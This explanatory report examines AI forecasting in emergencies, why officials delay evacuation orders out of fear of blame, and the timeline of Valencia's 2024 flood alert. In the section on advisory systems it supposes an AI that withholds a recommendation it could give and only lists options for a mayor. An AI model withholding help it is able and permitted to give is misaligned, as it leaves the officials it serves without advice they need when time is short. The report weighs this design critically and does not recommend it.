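# Fear of blame and delay when AI advises and officials decide in emergencies

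## What does AI do in an emergency when officials keep the decision?

Most legal systems give the power to order an evacuation or send an official alert to a few public officials, such as a mayor, sheriff, governor or head of a civil protection agency. These officials have always relied on analysis from hydrologists, meteorologists and fire crews. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of that analysis, often faster than people did and sometimes better, but officials still mostly decide whether to give the order.

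Leaving the decision with officials may cause delay. An official who evacuates a town for a flood that never comes has to answer for it, and so does one who waits too long. Political scientists call it blame avoidance when officials act, or fail to act, to escape blame, even where another choice would serve the public better. If officials put off hard orders for that reason, a faster forecast may not lead to an earlier order. How much this matters depends first on what AI does in emergencies today and which steps it speeds up.

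### Forecasts, fires and damage maps

Flood forecasting has perhaps the widest reach. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes Google's forecasts of river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries, including places without physical gauges. Flash floods in cities are harder to forecast, partly because good records of past ones are scarce. Google used its Gemini language model to build a dataset of past flash floods from millions of public reports, and it now forecasts them in cities up to 24 hours ahead.

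In fires, AI mostly does detection and tracking. Google uses AI and satellite images to map the edges of active wildfires in 34 countries, and shows them in its search and map services, including to people who are driving. It is also collaborating on FireSat, a satellite constellation intended to find fires as small as five by five metres and check again every 20 minutes.

After a disaster strikes, AI helps to assess its effects. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid review by European science academies for the European Commission's emergency response centre, describes software that finds damaged buildings and roads in satellite and drone images in near real time. Domfeh and Dancy's *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025), a review of 51 studies, describes AIDR, a platform that sorts Twitter posts during a crisis.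 People label a small batch of posts, the software learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats as events change. In the response to an earthquake in Pakistan, AIDR scored 80 percent on a standard measure of sorting, on which random guessing scores 50 and perfect sorting scores 100.

These products are often proxies for what an official needs to know. SAPEA points out that a satellite image may show how far floodwater has spread but not how many people in that area lack safe drinking water. Overall, the academies judge that AI does best at standardised, data-heavy tasks in hazards that recur, such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It does worse where local knowledge matters or events have no close precedent, and some models are overconfident when conditions have moved away from their training data. That overconfidence is a problem for anyone deciding on an evacuation, because the flood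 that kills many people is often unlike any the town has seen before. However, SAPEA also cites progress in predicting rare, extreme tropical cyclones.

### The hurricane forecasters

The US National Hurricane Center's (NHC) use of Google DeepMind's weather model is a good example of AI advice that works. Older forecasting needed a coarse global model for a storm's track and a fine local one for its strength. DeepMind trained a single model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 past storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *WeatherNext* (2026), which is fast enough to simulate 1,000 possible futures for each storm and estimate the chance of hurricane-force wind at a given place. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The scientific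 paper behind the announcement, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), has four NHC staff among its authors.

The centre began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which blend several models' forecasts, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start where Hurricane Isaias would make landfall. The storm struck the Florida Panhandle in October 2026, but conventional models at first forecast a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. The centre's own blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's did.

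Human specialists still write and issue the official forecast, at some loss of accuracy. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days through the first week of September 2026. Lowry, a former adviser to the centre, explains that forecasters accept some loss because a model's track can swing back and forth with each new run, and a mayor planning a large evacuation cannot follow those swings. The specialists therefore move the official track gradually, once they are satisfied that a shift is real. Brown adds that they consult live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure, and choose which models to trust for a given storm.

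So the human step makes the forecasts less accurate but steadier, and that trade looks defensible. But this is an easy case for two reasons. First, the centre updates its forecast every six hours while a hurricane is active, so the forecasters can be cautious about what they say but can hardly delay saying it. An official weighing an evacuation usually has no such deadline. Second, the forecasters do not order anyone to leave. State and local officials must still make that decision, however good the forecast is.

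### Three ways of stopping short

An advisory AI is a system that can inform or recommend but cannot order or trigger an action. It presents facts or options, with or without a recommendation, and a person chooses. How it does this matters a good deal to that person.

Most of the systems described so far give **information only**. A map of a fire's edge or a set of 1,000 storm tracks contains no advice about whom to evacuate. If the forecast gives a 30% chance that a river will top its banks tonight, the official still has to decide whether 30% is high enough to act. The probability above which an official acts is called the action threshold. With information-only systems, only the official knows this threshold unless somebody has written it down beforehand.

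Other systems **recommend and wait for approval**. Domfeh and Dancy describe DisasterResponseGPT, a language model that its developers, Goecks and Waytowich, supplied with disaster response guidelines. It drafts several plans of action within seconds, and people check them before acting. SAPEA mentions dashboards that offer responders recommendations, and language models that serve as a "co-pilot" for crisis messages and the use of resources. Such systems exist, though some are still research, and the examples tend to involve planning and logistics. Advice on whether to evacuate a district seems much rarer.

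An AI could also **decline to recommend**. Suppose a mayor asks a capable language model whether to clear the riverside tonight. The model could give an answer, but it only lists the forecast, the options and the likely harms of each, and leaves the choice to the mayor. For evacuation orders this is so far hypothetical, since no deployed warning system is publicly known to work this way, but SAPEA gives two reasons why someone might build one. The academies hold that people should not refer morally difficult trade-offs to an AI tool at all. An evacuation is arguably such a trade-off, because officials must weigh a risk to life against certain disruption and some danger on the roads. The academies also want systems to report calibrated confidence, so that users can tell when a model is outside familiar conditions, and a designer could reasonably make a system withhold its advice at that point.

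Engineers use broader categories. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, nothing happens until a person approves it. All three kinds of advisory AI belong in this category. A "human-on-the-loop" system acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. A "human-out-of-the-loop" system runs without routine oversight. SAPEA found no evidence yet on what levels of control are adequate for different uses in crisis management, so it is largely unknown which category suits which emergency task.

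Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when the official cannot question the advice. Brian McNoldy, a career hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the DeepMind model gets the right answer "makes us a little uncomfortable". A county official in an emergency has far less expertise, and may either distrust a sound forecast or approve a poor one. The second error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

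### Why the decision stays with people

The first reason officials keep the decision is that emergency law assigns it to named offices. Chapter 418 of the Texas Government Code, for example, lets a mayor or a county judge (the elected head of a county's government) order people out of a threatened area, and Florida's emergency management statute gives the governor a comparable power. Under such laws, software has no authority to order anything, however accurate it is. An official may rely on it heavily, but the official still issues the order and must explain it afterwards to voters, inquiries and courts.

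The European Union's AI Act, which people often cite as a second reason for officials to keep the decision, gives limited support for it. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which must be designed so that people can monitor them, understand them and intervene. SAPEA reads the article as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks, even when time is critical. On that reading, the article still doesn't require a person to make every decision, because a trained person can also monitor a system that acts by itself and intervene to stop it.

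Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, also covers only part of disaster management. It includes AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, prioritises their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. According to SAPEA, it does not cover general early warning, situational awareness or risk prediction unless the tool directly affects dispatching or access to public benefits. In a flood, software that ranks emergency calls would therefore fall under Article 14, but the model whose forecast prompts the evacuation probably would not, unless it qualified by another route, such as being a safety component of critical infrastructure.

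These rules also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same new date and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

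Where the Act does apply, keeping a person in charge does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from draft guidelines the Commission issued in May 2026 that human involvement is necessary to comply with the high-risk rules but does not affect whether they apply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) illustrate this with welfare benefits. A chatbot that advises a case handler on how the law applies to a particular claim is high-risk, even though the case handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age, is not high-risk, provided the case handler reviews them. This distinction is close to the one between recommending and informing. If regulators applied it to emergency dispatch, developers would have a legal incentive to build tools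 that only inform.

Anthropic, in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), tells its Claude models to generally put safety first when aims conflict, meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. The company's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' conduct, subject to human oversight, and counts human agency among its five values. These are general principles for general-purpose models and should not be read as evacuation policy. A model can tell a mayor bluntly that the riverside should be cleared without reducing the mayor's authority, so respect for oversight is a much stronger reason for an AI not to send the order itself than for it to withhold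 advice.

### The time budget

Whether a human decision costs lives depends on how much time there is. Lead time is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the moment the danger arrives. For everyone to get out, five stages have to fit inside it:

detection + analysis + decision + sending + movement ≤ lead time

Decision time starts when an official receives usable analysis and ends when the official gives the order. Sending time is how long it takes to write the alert and get it to people's phones, radios and doors. Movement time is how long people need to notice the alert, believe it, pack and travel.

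In a hypothetical town below a river gorge, the first sign of trouble comes 240 minutes before the water arrives. Without AI, the flood office needs 90 minutes to detect the danger and work out what it means. AI cuts this to 10 minutes. With or without AI, the responsible official takes 120 minutes to decide, the alert takes 15 minutes to send, and the town takes 120 minutes to evacuate.

| Stage (minutes) | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a one-hour decision |
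|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and analysis | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Sending | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Movement | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 345 | 265 | 205 |
| Against a lead time of 240 | 105 too late | 25 too late | 35 to spare |

The AI saves 80 minutes here, but the last residents are still on the road when the water comes. Better AI of the same kind would not get them out in time, because even if detection and analysis took no time, the total would be 255 minutes, which is 15 too many. The official's decision takes up 57% of the time before the order in the first case and 92% in the second, so nearly all the time that could still be saved before the order is in that decision.

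In the same figures, the time left for the official to decide is the lead time minus every other stage. Without AI that was 15 minutes, hardly enough for a few phone calls. With AI it is 95 minutes. AI makes a nearly impossible decision feasible, and the town loses the benefit only because the official takes 25 minutes longer than that.

This sum simplifies real emergencies. Stages can overlap, since an official can start conferring before the analysis is complete, and some residents leave without being told. An official who takes two hours to decide may spend them finding out whether the bridge is open or how to move a nursing home. A long decision is therefore not evidence of fear of blame, because the budget measures only the effect of the time taken, whatever the reason for it.

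How much harm a delay does depends on the hazard. Two hours hardly matter when a hurricane is five days away, but they can use up all the time there is to act in a flash flood or a wind-driven fire. An earthquake leaves no time for a human decision, and the phone alerts that Matias and Brandt describe go out within seconds, without an official deciding on each one. AI can also lengthen the warning time by finding the first usable sign earlier, as DeepMind's model does for hurricanes. An extra day should leave room for even a slow decision, though the official could also spend it waiting for the next forecast.

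## Why would an official delay an order that may save lives?

An official may take 120 minutes over a decision when only 95 are available because giving the order can bring blame that waiting does not. Political scientists developed this explanation mostly by studying elections, welfare cuts and administrative scandals, and much of their evidence concerns what politicians do after something has gone wrong. Applying it to an evacuation order takes extra steps of reasoning, some weaker than others.

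### Losses, gains and blame

The American political scientist Kent Weaver gave the theory its best-known form in a 1986 article. He started from the claim that voters have a "negativity bias", meaning that a loss, or even the threat of one, moves them more than a gain of the same size. A politician who takes $100 from one group and gives it to another therefore makes more enemies than friends. If that is right, politicians who want to stay in office should care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Weaver argued that they therefore keep awkward choices off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to somebody else or join whichever side is winning. They even give up discretion that could have earned them credit, as when a legislature lets a formula set each year's pension increase instead of voting for it.

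An evacuation order fits this account fairly well. It causes losses immediately, whereas without an order nobody is harmed until the flood arrives. People may have to close a shop or sleep on the floor of a school gym, and some may even crash on a crowded road, and they know exactly who gave the order. The order can prevent greater harm, but for some hours nobody can be sure that harm would have happened.

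Voters do not punish every loss, though. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits, even though welfare is one of the main fields in which scholars have applied blame avoidance theory. These findings matter less for the question of delay, because an official who expects blame will hesitate whether or not it would have come. But they are a reason not to infer how voters behave from what officials fear.

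### Before and after the blame starts

*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) sorts ways of avoiding blame by what officials try to change. With presentational strategies, officials try to sway public opinion through excuses, justifications and spin. With agency strategies, they limit their formal responsibility, often by delegating. With policy strategies, they adopt procedures that leave them no discretion, or pick the option that will attract the least criticism. Officials can make excuses at any time, but delegation and procedures protect them only if they are in place before the blame starts.

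Policy strategies are the most likely to slow an evacuation. Christopher Hood's list of them in a later book, *The Blame Game*, includes keeping to a protocol, doing what everyone else does, leaving the choice to individuals, and not acting at all. A county emergency official can wait until the river gauge reaches the figure in the plan, or until the neighbouring county has ordered its people out. The official can also "advise residents to consider leaving", which makes staying their own choice. Some of this is good practice. A protocol with the right gauge level helps an official act faster, and it does harm only when the official follows it to avoid blame in conditions it does not fit.

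Hood and colleagues studied how officials responded to criticism after two British exam failures. In Scotland in 2000, missing or incomplete data affected 16,748 of about 147,000 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards had shifted grade boundaries, and 1,945 candidates got better overall grades when the boards corrected this. The researchers followed about 100 days of newspaper criticism and classified the officials' responses. They expected officials to deny the problem first, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when they could no longer deny it. The responses loosely fitted this pattern, and ministers took two to three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility.

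Separate agencies ran the exams in both countries, but England's education secretary still resigned, and Hood and colleagues came to doubt that delegation protects ministers when operations fail. An official who delays because they expect others to be blamed may therefore be wrong, and will find out only afterwards.

An official deciding in an emergency cannot know how much blame a given outcome will bring, because that depends partly on a political dispute that has not started yet. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell argue that after a major emergency both the government and its critics try to escape blame, and each side promotes its own account of the causes and of who was responsible, in what they call "framing contests". Their *Conclusions* (2008) adds that a crisis can shake people's understanding of the world so badly that existing authority loses its legitimacy. Hinterleitner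 (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, describes similar disputes as "microcosms of conflictual politics", in which opponents generate blame and incumbents manage it.

Deflecting blame may also be a poor tactic. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Officials who knew this might fear mistakes less. But the experiments compared two ways of talking about a crisis, so they do not show whether voters would forgive an early order more readily than a late one.

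### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how voters respond to spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They combined county results for the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each vote. Relief meant spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness meant spending beforehand, on things like flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, and adjusted for national swings and for how the county had voted last time.

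Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When federal relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's share of the vote there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. The researchers also estimate that a 1% rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over four years, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, and their tests ruled out an effect equal to that of relief.

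Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 once they added the discounted benefits of later years. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. They estimate that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness, $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion. They concede that this is probably too high, since a sensible government does the most valuable projects first.

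The data do not support the simple explanation that voters are short-sighted. Even projects that a president started and finished within one term won no votes, and relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Bigger projects did no better than small ones. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. The researchers also suggest that voters may be unable to judge how bad a disaster would have been without preparation, though they did not test this directly. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) covers a later study in which researchers concluded that people oppose this spending because they lack information about its advantages or are misinformed about them, not because they lack experience with disasters. If so, explaining the benefits could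 change some minds.

These results concern presidents and budgets, so they are only indirect evidence about a mayor deciding whether to order an evacuation. A correct evacuation order should also earn more credit than a levee that holds, because people who left before a flood return to the wreckage and can see what they escaped, while a levee that holds leaves no damage to see.

Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, may be closer to the mayor's situation. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the mishandled response may have settled voters' opinion of the government before the money came. This is weak evidence because much else was going on in those elections, but it fits the idea that a failure in the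 first days of a disaster can do serious political damage to the people in charge.

### A model of the action threshold

If officials fear blame both for acting and for not acting, it isn't obvious whether the fear will lead them to act or to wait. A small model can illustrate this, though all its numbers are invented.

Suppose an evacuation causes society a loss of 1 unit whether or not disaster strikes, and prevents a loss of 20 units if it does. If the probability of disaster is p, the order is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1, so society's action threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

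Now take an official who cares only about blame. A needless order is one for a danger that does not arrive, and the public blames the official by an amount F for it. A missed order is one that the official does not give, or gives too late, for a danger that does arrive. It brings a larger amount of blame, M, but only part of that falls on this official. That part is the blame share, s, and the rest falls on ministers, forecasters, other agencies or nobody at all. So:

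expected blame for ordering = (1 − p) × F

expected blame for not ordering = p × s × M

The official gives the order when not ordering carries more expected blame, which is when

p > F / (F + sM)

| Case | F | M | s | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official bears all the blame | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Official bears half | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 9.1% |
| Official bears a tenth | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 33% |
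| After a scandal, official bears all | 1 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| After a scandal, official bears a tenth | 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 4.8% |

An official who bears all the blame for a disaster orders an evacuation at almost the same level of risk as society would want. (The small gap exists because society pays for the evacuation even when the flood comes, while nobody blames the official for a correct order.) An official who expects to bear a tenth of that blame waits until the chance of disaster is one in three. If the forecast chance is 20%, this official expects blame of 0.8 for ordering and 0.4 for not ordering, and so doesn't order, although on average an order would cost society 1 and save it 4.

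When danger becomes clear gradually, a higher threshold means a later order. Suppose the probability of a flood in the town below the gorge starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points an hour. Sending the alert and getting people out takes 135 of the 240 minutes of lead time, so the order has to go out by minute 105. The official who bears all the blame gives the order when the probability passes 4.8%, at minute 29, with over an hour to spare. Given the same forecast, the official who bears a tenth of the blame waits until it passes 33%, at minute 200, and is 95 minutes too late.

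Blame can also make officials order too many evacuations. If a scandal over a missed order raises M to 200, an official who bears all of the blame will evacuate a town on a 0.5% chance of disaster. Of 201 orders at that threshold, about 200 would be needless. But an official who bears only a tenth of the blame will act at 4.8%, which is close to what society would want, so the scandal could correct that official's bias towards waiting.

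Whether this result would hold in a real emergency depends heavily on whether officials share the blame for a missed order but not for a needless one. That assumption is plausible, because only an order that is given carries a signature. But if officials share both kinds of blame equally, s cancels out and the threshold returns to 4.8%. That could happen where the law names one person who can give the order, since everyone then knows who failed to give it.

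The model also assumes that F and M stay the same whatever the forecast, though the public would probably be angrier about a failure to give the order after a 60% forecast than after a 10% one. The model leaves out any credit for a correct order, assumes that the order prevents the whole loss, and allows only a single yes-or-no choice. Research on false alarms is relevant to the size of F, and experiments on how people divide blame between officials and algorithms are relevant to s.

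The least realistic assumption is that the official cares only about blame. If the official who bears a tenth of the blame instead gives each unit of society's costs and losses the same weight as a unit of blame, that official's threshold falls from 33% to 8.7%. In the gorge town, the order then comes after 52 minutes, which is in time. Ordinary concern for the residents removes most of the distortion in this example. For blame alone to cause a deadly delay, the official would have to give that concern quite little weight, or the lead time would have to be much shorter.

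Better forecasts can shorten the delay, but they may also lengthen it. For an official with a blame share of a tenth and no concern for residents, fear of blame delays the order only while the probability is between 5% and 33%. If AI raises the forecast from 2% to 90% in one step, even this official acts at once. But the first signs of a rare event usually come with low probabilities, so an AI that finds danger earlier may leave officials for longer in the range where an order is worthwhile but fear of blame delays it.

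### Waiting for a better forecast

Even officials who don't fear blame can have a good reason to wait. The next forecast may show that the flood will miss the town, in which case nobody has to leave. But waiting leaves people less time to evacuate if the flood does come.

Under the same invented costs, waiting is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose the probability of a flood is 20%, and a forecast due in an hour will settle whether it is coming. Ordering an evacuation now costs 1 unit whether or not the flood comes. If the official waits, the town evacuates only if the flood is coming, but the delay makes it too late to avert some share, L, of the 20-unit loss. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (1 + 20L), which is less than 1 as long as L is below 0.2. So the official should wait if the delay would forfeit less than a fifth of what an immediate order could save. That threshold rises to 45%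 if the probability of a flood is 10%, and falls to 5% if the probability is 50%.

These figures overstate the value of waiting, because a real forecast seldom removes the uncertainty. Waiting for information is useful only if the information could change what the official does.

L also depends on the hazard. For a distant hurricane, it is close to zero, and the next forecast may well change the predicted track. In the gorge town, L is zero until minute 105 and then climbs quickly. In principle, the ideal official would use every minute up to that point to learn more, and would rightly use some of the 80 minutes that AI saves there to wait. But the 240 minutes are themselves a forecast. A road may flood early, or a fire may cut off the only way out, so a careful official would stop waiting well before minute 105.

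Fear of blame is hard to recognise because "We were waiting for the next model run" can be a sound reason or an excuse, and the official may not know which it is. An official who is really waiting for information should be able to say what result would change the decision, and by what time the order must go out regardless. They also have good reason to call in bus drivers, open shelters and move hospital patients in the meantime, because these steps cost little compared with a full evacuation and save time later. An official who is avoiding the decision has less reason to prepare, since visible preparations would show that they knew about the danger.

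### Other causes of delay

Officials can also delay an order for common reasons other than fear of blame. They may lack the necessary information, have too much to deal with, not know who has the authority, or not believe the forecast.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The forecast reached the official late, and the order followed soon after | Faster analysis and delivery |
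| Overload | Messages went unread, and urgent but uncontroversial jobs slipped too | Fewer and clearer messages, more staff |
| Unclear authority | Officials asked each other who could sign, or each assumed that another would | One named decision-maker |
| Disbelief | The official called the forecast wrong at the time and took no precautions, even private ones | Forecasts with a known record, and someone to explain them |
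| Fear of blame | The official believed the forecast, had the time and the authority, and still held back while discussing criticism or who should sign | A change in who answers for what |

Faster AI analysis directly helps only when officials delay because they lack information. It could worsen overload if it adds another stream of alerts, and it could increase disbelief if nobody in the room can explain the result.

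Fear of blame can contribute to these causes. Authority may be unclear because officials arranged it that way years earlier, which would be an agency strategy in Hood's sense. An official may also find it easier to doubt a forecast that calls for an unpopular order. In such cases the unclear authority or the doubt is real, but naming a decision-maker or explaining the forecast may help less than the table implies.

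Officials' later accounts are poor evidence. "Nobody told us" may be true, but an official who has reached the stage of the staged retreat where they admit the problem and still deny responsibility would be expected to say it anyway. Opponents have the opposite incentive and tend to describe any delay as cowardice or neglect. The dispute over Valencia's 2024 flood alert, for instance, has been about both what officials knew and who could send the alert. Records made before anyone knew the outcome are much more useful, such as call logs, drafts of the alert, messages between officials and the time each forecast arrived. Even these can mislead, because people who fear blame may avoid writing things down.

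Comparing officials can provide evidence about the effect of blame that the records of one disaster cannot. If blame matters, officials with similar forecasts and powers should issue orders at different times when they face different amounts of it, for example just before an election or just after a scandal in a neighbouring county. Missing information alone would not produce that pattern. But a scandal also tends to bring new equipment, new training and greater awareness of the danger, any of which could make the next order faster. An experiment avoids this problem by giving every participant the same forecast and varying only who will have to answer for the result, though nobody's town or career is at risk.

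## Why did Valencia's flood alert go out at 20:11?

On 29 October 2024, torrential rain inland sent floodwater through the towns south of the city of Valencia, in eastern Spain. Spaniards call the disaster "the dana", after the Spanish term for a pocket of cold air that breaks away from the main flow high in the atmosphere. The regional government sent a phone alert through the ES-Alert system at 20:11, after people had died in several towns. An investigating judge has since gathered messages, drafts and video from that day.

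Counts of the dead differ by date and area. *La jueza de la dana cierra el curso judicial* (Marco, 2026) put the toll at 231 in July 2026, and Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* gives 230 for the province of Valencia. Figures for all of Spain are about 240 because they include deaths in Castilla–La Mancha and Andalusia. A senior climatologist at the state weather agency, AEMET, says that most victims died in places where it had not rained, so many had little reason to expect a flood.

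### The day by the clock

Many of the times below come from a chronology by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024). The ministry is responsible for AEMET and the local river authority, so it has an interest in showing that both gave warning. Most of the rest come from Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, who testified to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026. The Congreso de los Diputados (2026), the lower house of Spain's parliament, published the transcript.

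| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for the province's southern coast |
| 9:43 | AEMET tells the region that the red warning now covers the northern coast and interior too, until 18:00 |
| 12:07 | The river authority emails that the Poyo ravine is carrying 264 cubic metres a second and rising |
| 13:42 to 16:13 | Three more emails report the Poyo falling, finally to 28.7 |
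| About 17:15 | The regional emergency committee, Cecopi, has begun to meet, and Suárez suggests a mass phone message |
| About 17:40 | Suárez proposes an alert in case the Forata dam fails |
| 18:05 | The river authority reports that the dam is in danger of breaking or serious damage |
| About 18:15 | Officials agree on a milder text |
| 18:30 | The Poyo bursts its banks in Torrent |
| 18:38 | The agreed text reaches the staff who can send it |
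| 18:43 | The river authority emails that the Poyo is carrying 1,686 cubic metres a second and rising |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out to the whole province |

The Poyo, which is usually dry, runs through the towns where many of the victims lived. For two and a half hours in the afternoon the river authority sent no email about its flow, and the next flow it reported was almost 60 times the previous one. But the region got other signs of danger during that gap. According to the ministry, the river authority emailed the emergency centre seven automatic warnings of heavy rain around the Poyo and the town of Chiva, upstream. At 16:23 AEMET also phoned the region to say that a very slow storm just west of Valencia had dropped more than 100 millimetres of rain in an hour.

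Suárez testified that the committee first concentrated on Utiel and Requena, inland towns where people were stranded on roofs, and then on the Forata dam, which he said "hijacked" its attention. The emergency line received 19,000 calls that day, and the centre had no capacity to sort them for the committee. By his account, the people in the room began to see that the flood affected nearly the whole province only after about 19:10.

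Meanwhile they were discussing what the alert should say. Suárez's first draft, written with the dam in mind, recommended going to high ground immediately. José Miguel Basset, the fire chief, objected that this could cause a stampede, and they agreed to tell people to stay at home instead. Some senior officials wanted to tell mayors first and called a videoconference, which no mayor managed to join. The regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas, asked whether she had the legal power to confine people, because pandemic restrictions had led to many court challenges. The committee also stopped for about 45 minutes after hearing the worst prospects for the dam.

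Suárez had earlier told the judge that changes to words and accents in the Spanish and Valencian versions also took time (Rallo, 2025, *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*). Pradas admits writing the notes on the draft (Diari València, *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes*). But she denies that her requests delayed the alert or that officials debated the text before 19:00 (Ara, 2025, *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas and the Fire*).

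The committee also considered sending people in three districts to upper floors, according to phone messages described in Diari València's *Drought* (a mistranslation of "dana"). Pradas told José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to regional president Carlos Mazón, that she was thinking of confining the whole province. Cuenca replied at 19:54, "Salo, no confining anyone, please. Calm," according to a deputy who read the message out in another hearing at the Congreso de los Diputados. The alert sent 17 minutes later told people to avoid travelling. A second alert, for a smaller area, told people to go to high ground.

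### Who could send it

The regional flood plan gives one person, its director, the power to decide how to protect the public and what to tell them. At lower levels of emergency, the interior minister delegates this role to the head of the region's emergencies agency, then Emilio Argüeso, but takes it back at level 2. The region went to level 2 in the early afternoon to call in the army's emergency unit, and from then on the decision was up to the minister, Pradas. The national government's delegate in Valencia, Pilar Bernabé, sat on the committee but did not direct the plan.

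Suárez said there was "absolutely no" technical obstacle to sending the alert earlier, and that the two staff it required were ready. But no technician would send a mass alert without the director's permission. Another technician told the judge that Pradas had ordered them to wait for her authorisation, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*.

It is less clear how Pradas understood her own powers. Suárez, an engineer and not a lawyer, told her he thought the law let her confine people. Any doubt about this shouldn't have delayed every kind of alert, because she didn't need that power to recommend going upstairs. But the region had not written ES-Alert into its flood procedures, so she had no rule for when to use it or what to say.

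Pradas may also have been waiting for her superior, President Mazón. La Marea (2025) relays a La Vanguardia report that she held the alert until Mazón had arrived and spoken with her alone. Mazón denies holding it back. If the report is right, the official with the legal power to send the alert acted as though she needed the president's approval, but a press report is weak evidence.

### People who acted sooner

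The University of Valencia, which had set up an emergency committee years earlier, suspended classes because of the forecast and closed all its campuses at midday. The provincial council sent its staff home at about the same time, and several town halls also took precautions before the region did. About an hour and a half before the regional alert, the mayor of Carlet, a town downstream of the Forata dam, told residents to go to upper floors. At roughly the same time, the agreed text of the regional alert reached the staff who could have sent it.

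The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has cited the university's closure as evidence that the storm was foreseeable. According to Crónica Económica, she thinks the region should have convened the committee that morning based on the forecasts, at least to warn the public.

That is a reasonable argument for meeting earlier, but it applies less to the alert itself. The university only had to believe that the day would be dangerous in order to close, and it would have lost some teaching if it was wrong. An alert to a whole province has to tell people what to do, and advice to stay at home could protect a driver but endanger someone in a ground-floor flat.

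Carlet is the better comparison because its mayor gave specific advice during the same hours and could have been wrong. The mayor was also speaking to one town, and could hardly have expected a large committee to share the blame for saying nothing. But not every mayor had the same information. Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que la alcaldesa de València no*, reports that the judge found the mayor of Valencia city received no notice intended for alerting residents.

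### The blame and the court case

The conservative People's Party governed the region and the Socialists led the national government, so the dispute soon followed party lines. Mazón blamed the river authority, which answers to the national government. The ministry's chronology, published within weeks, lists six failed calls to Mazón or Cuenca between 19:51 and 20:19. The calls make Mazón look absent, but they began more than an hour after 18:38, so they don't explain why the alert had not gone out then.

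The regional leaders then turned against each other. Pradas, whom Mazón had dropped from the government in November 2024, gave the judge her phone messages. In one, sent at 14:11, she told Mazón that things were getting complicated in Utiel. TodoAlicante (2025) reports that he never answered and then began a restaurant lunch that lasted about five hours, including the conversation afterwards. Cuenca had told the judge that he and Pradas did not discuss sending the alert that day. Ara reports that the messages contradict this, and that Cuenca now maintains they were not orders.

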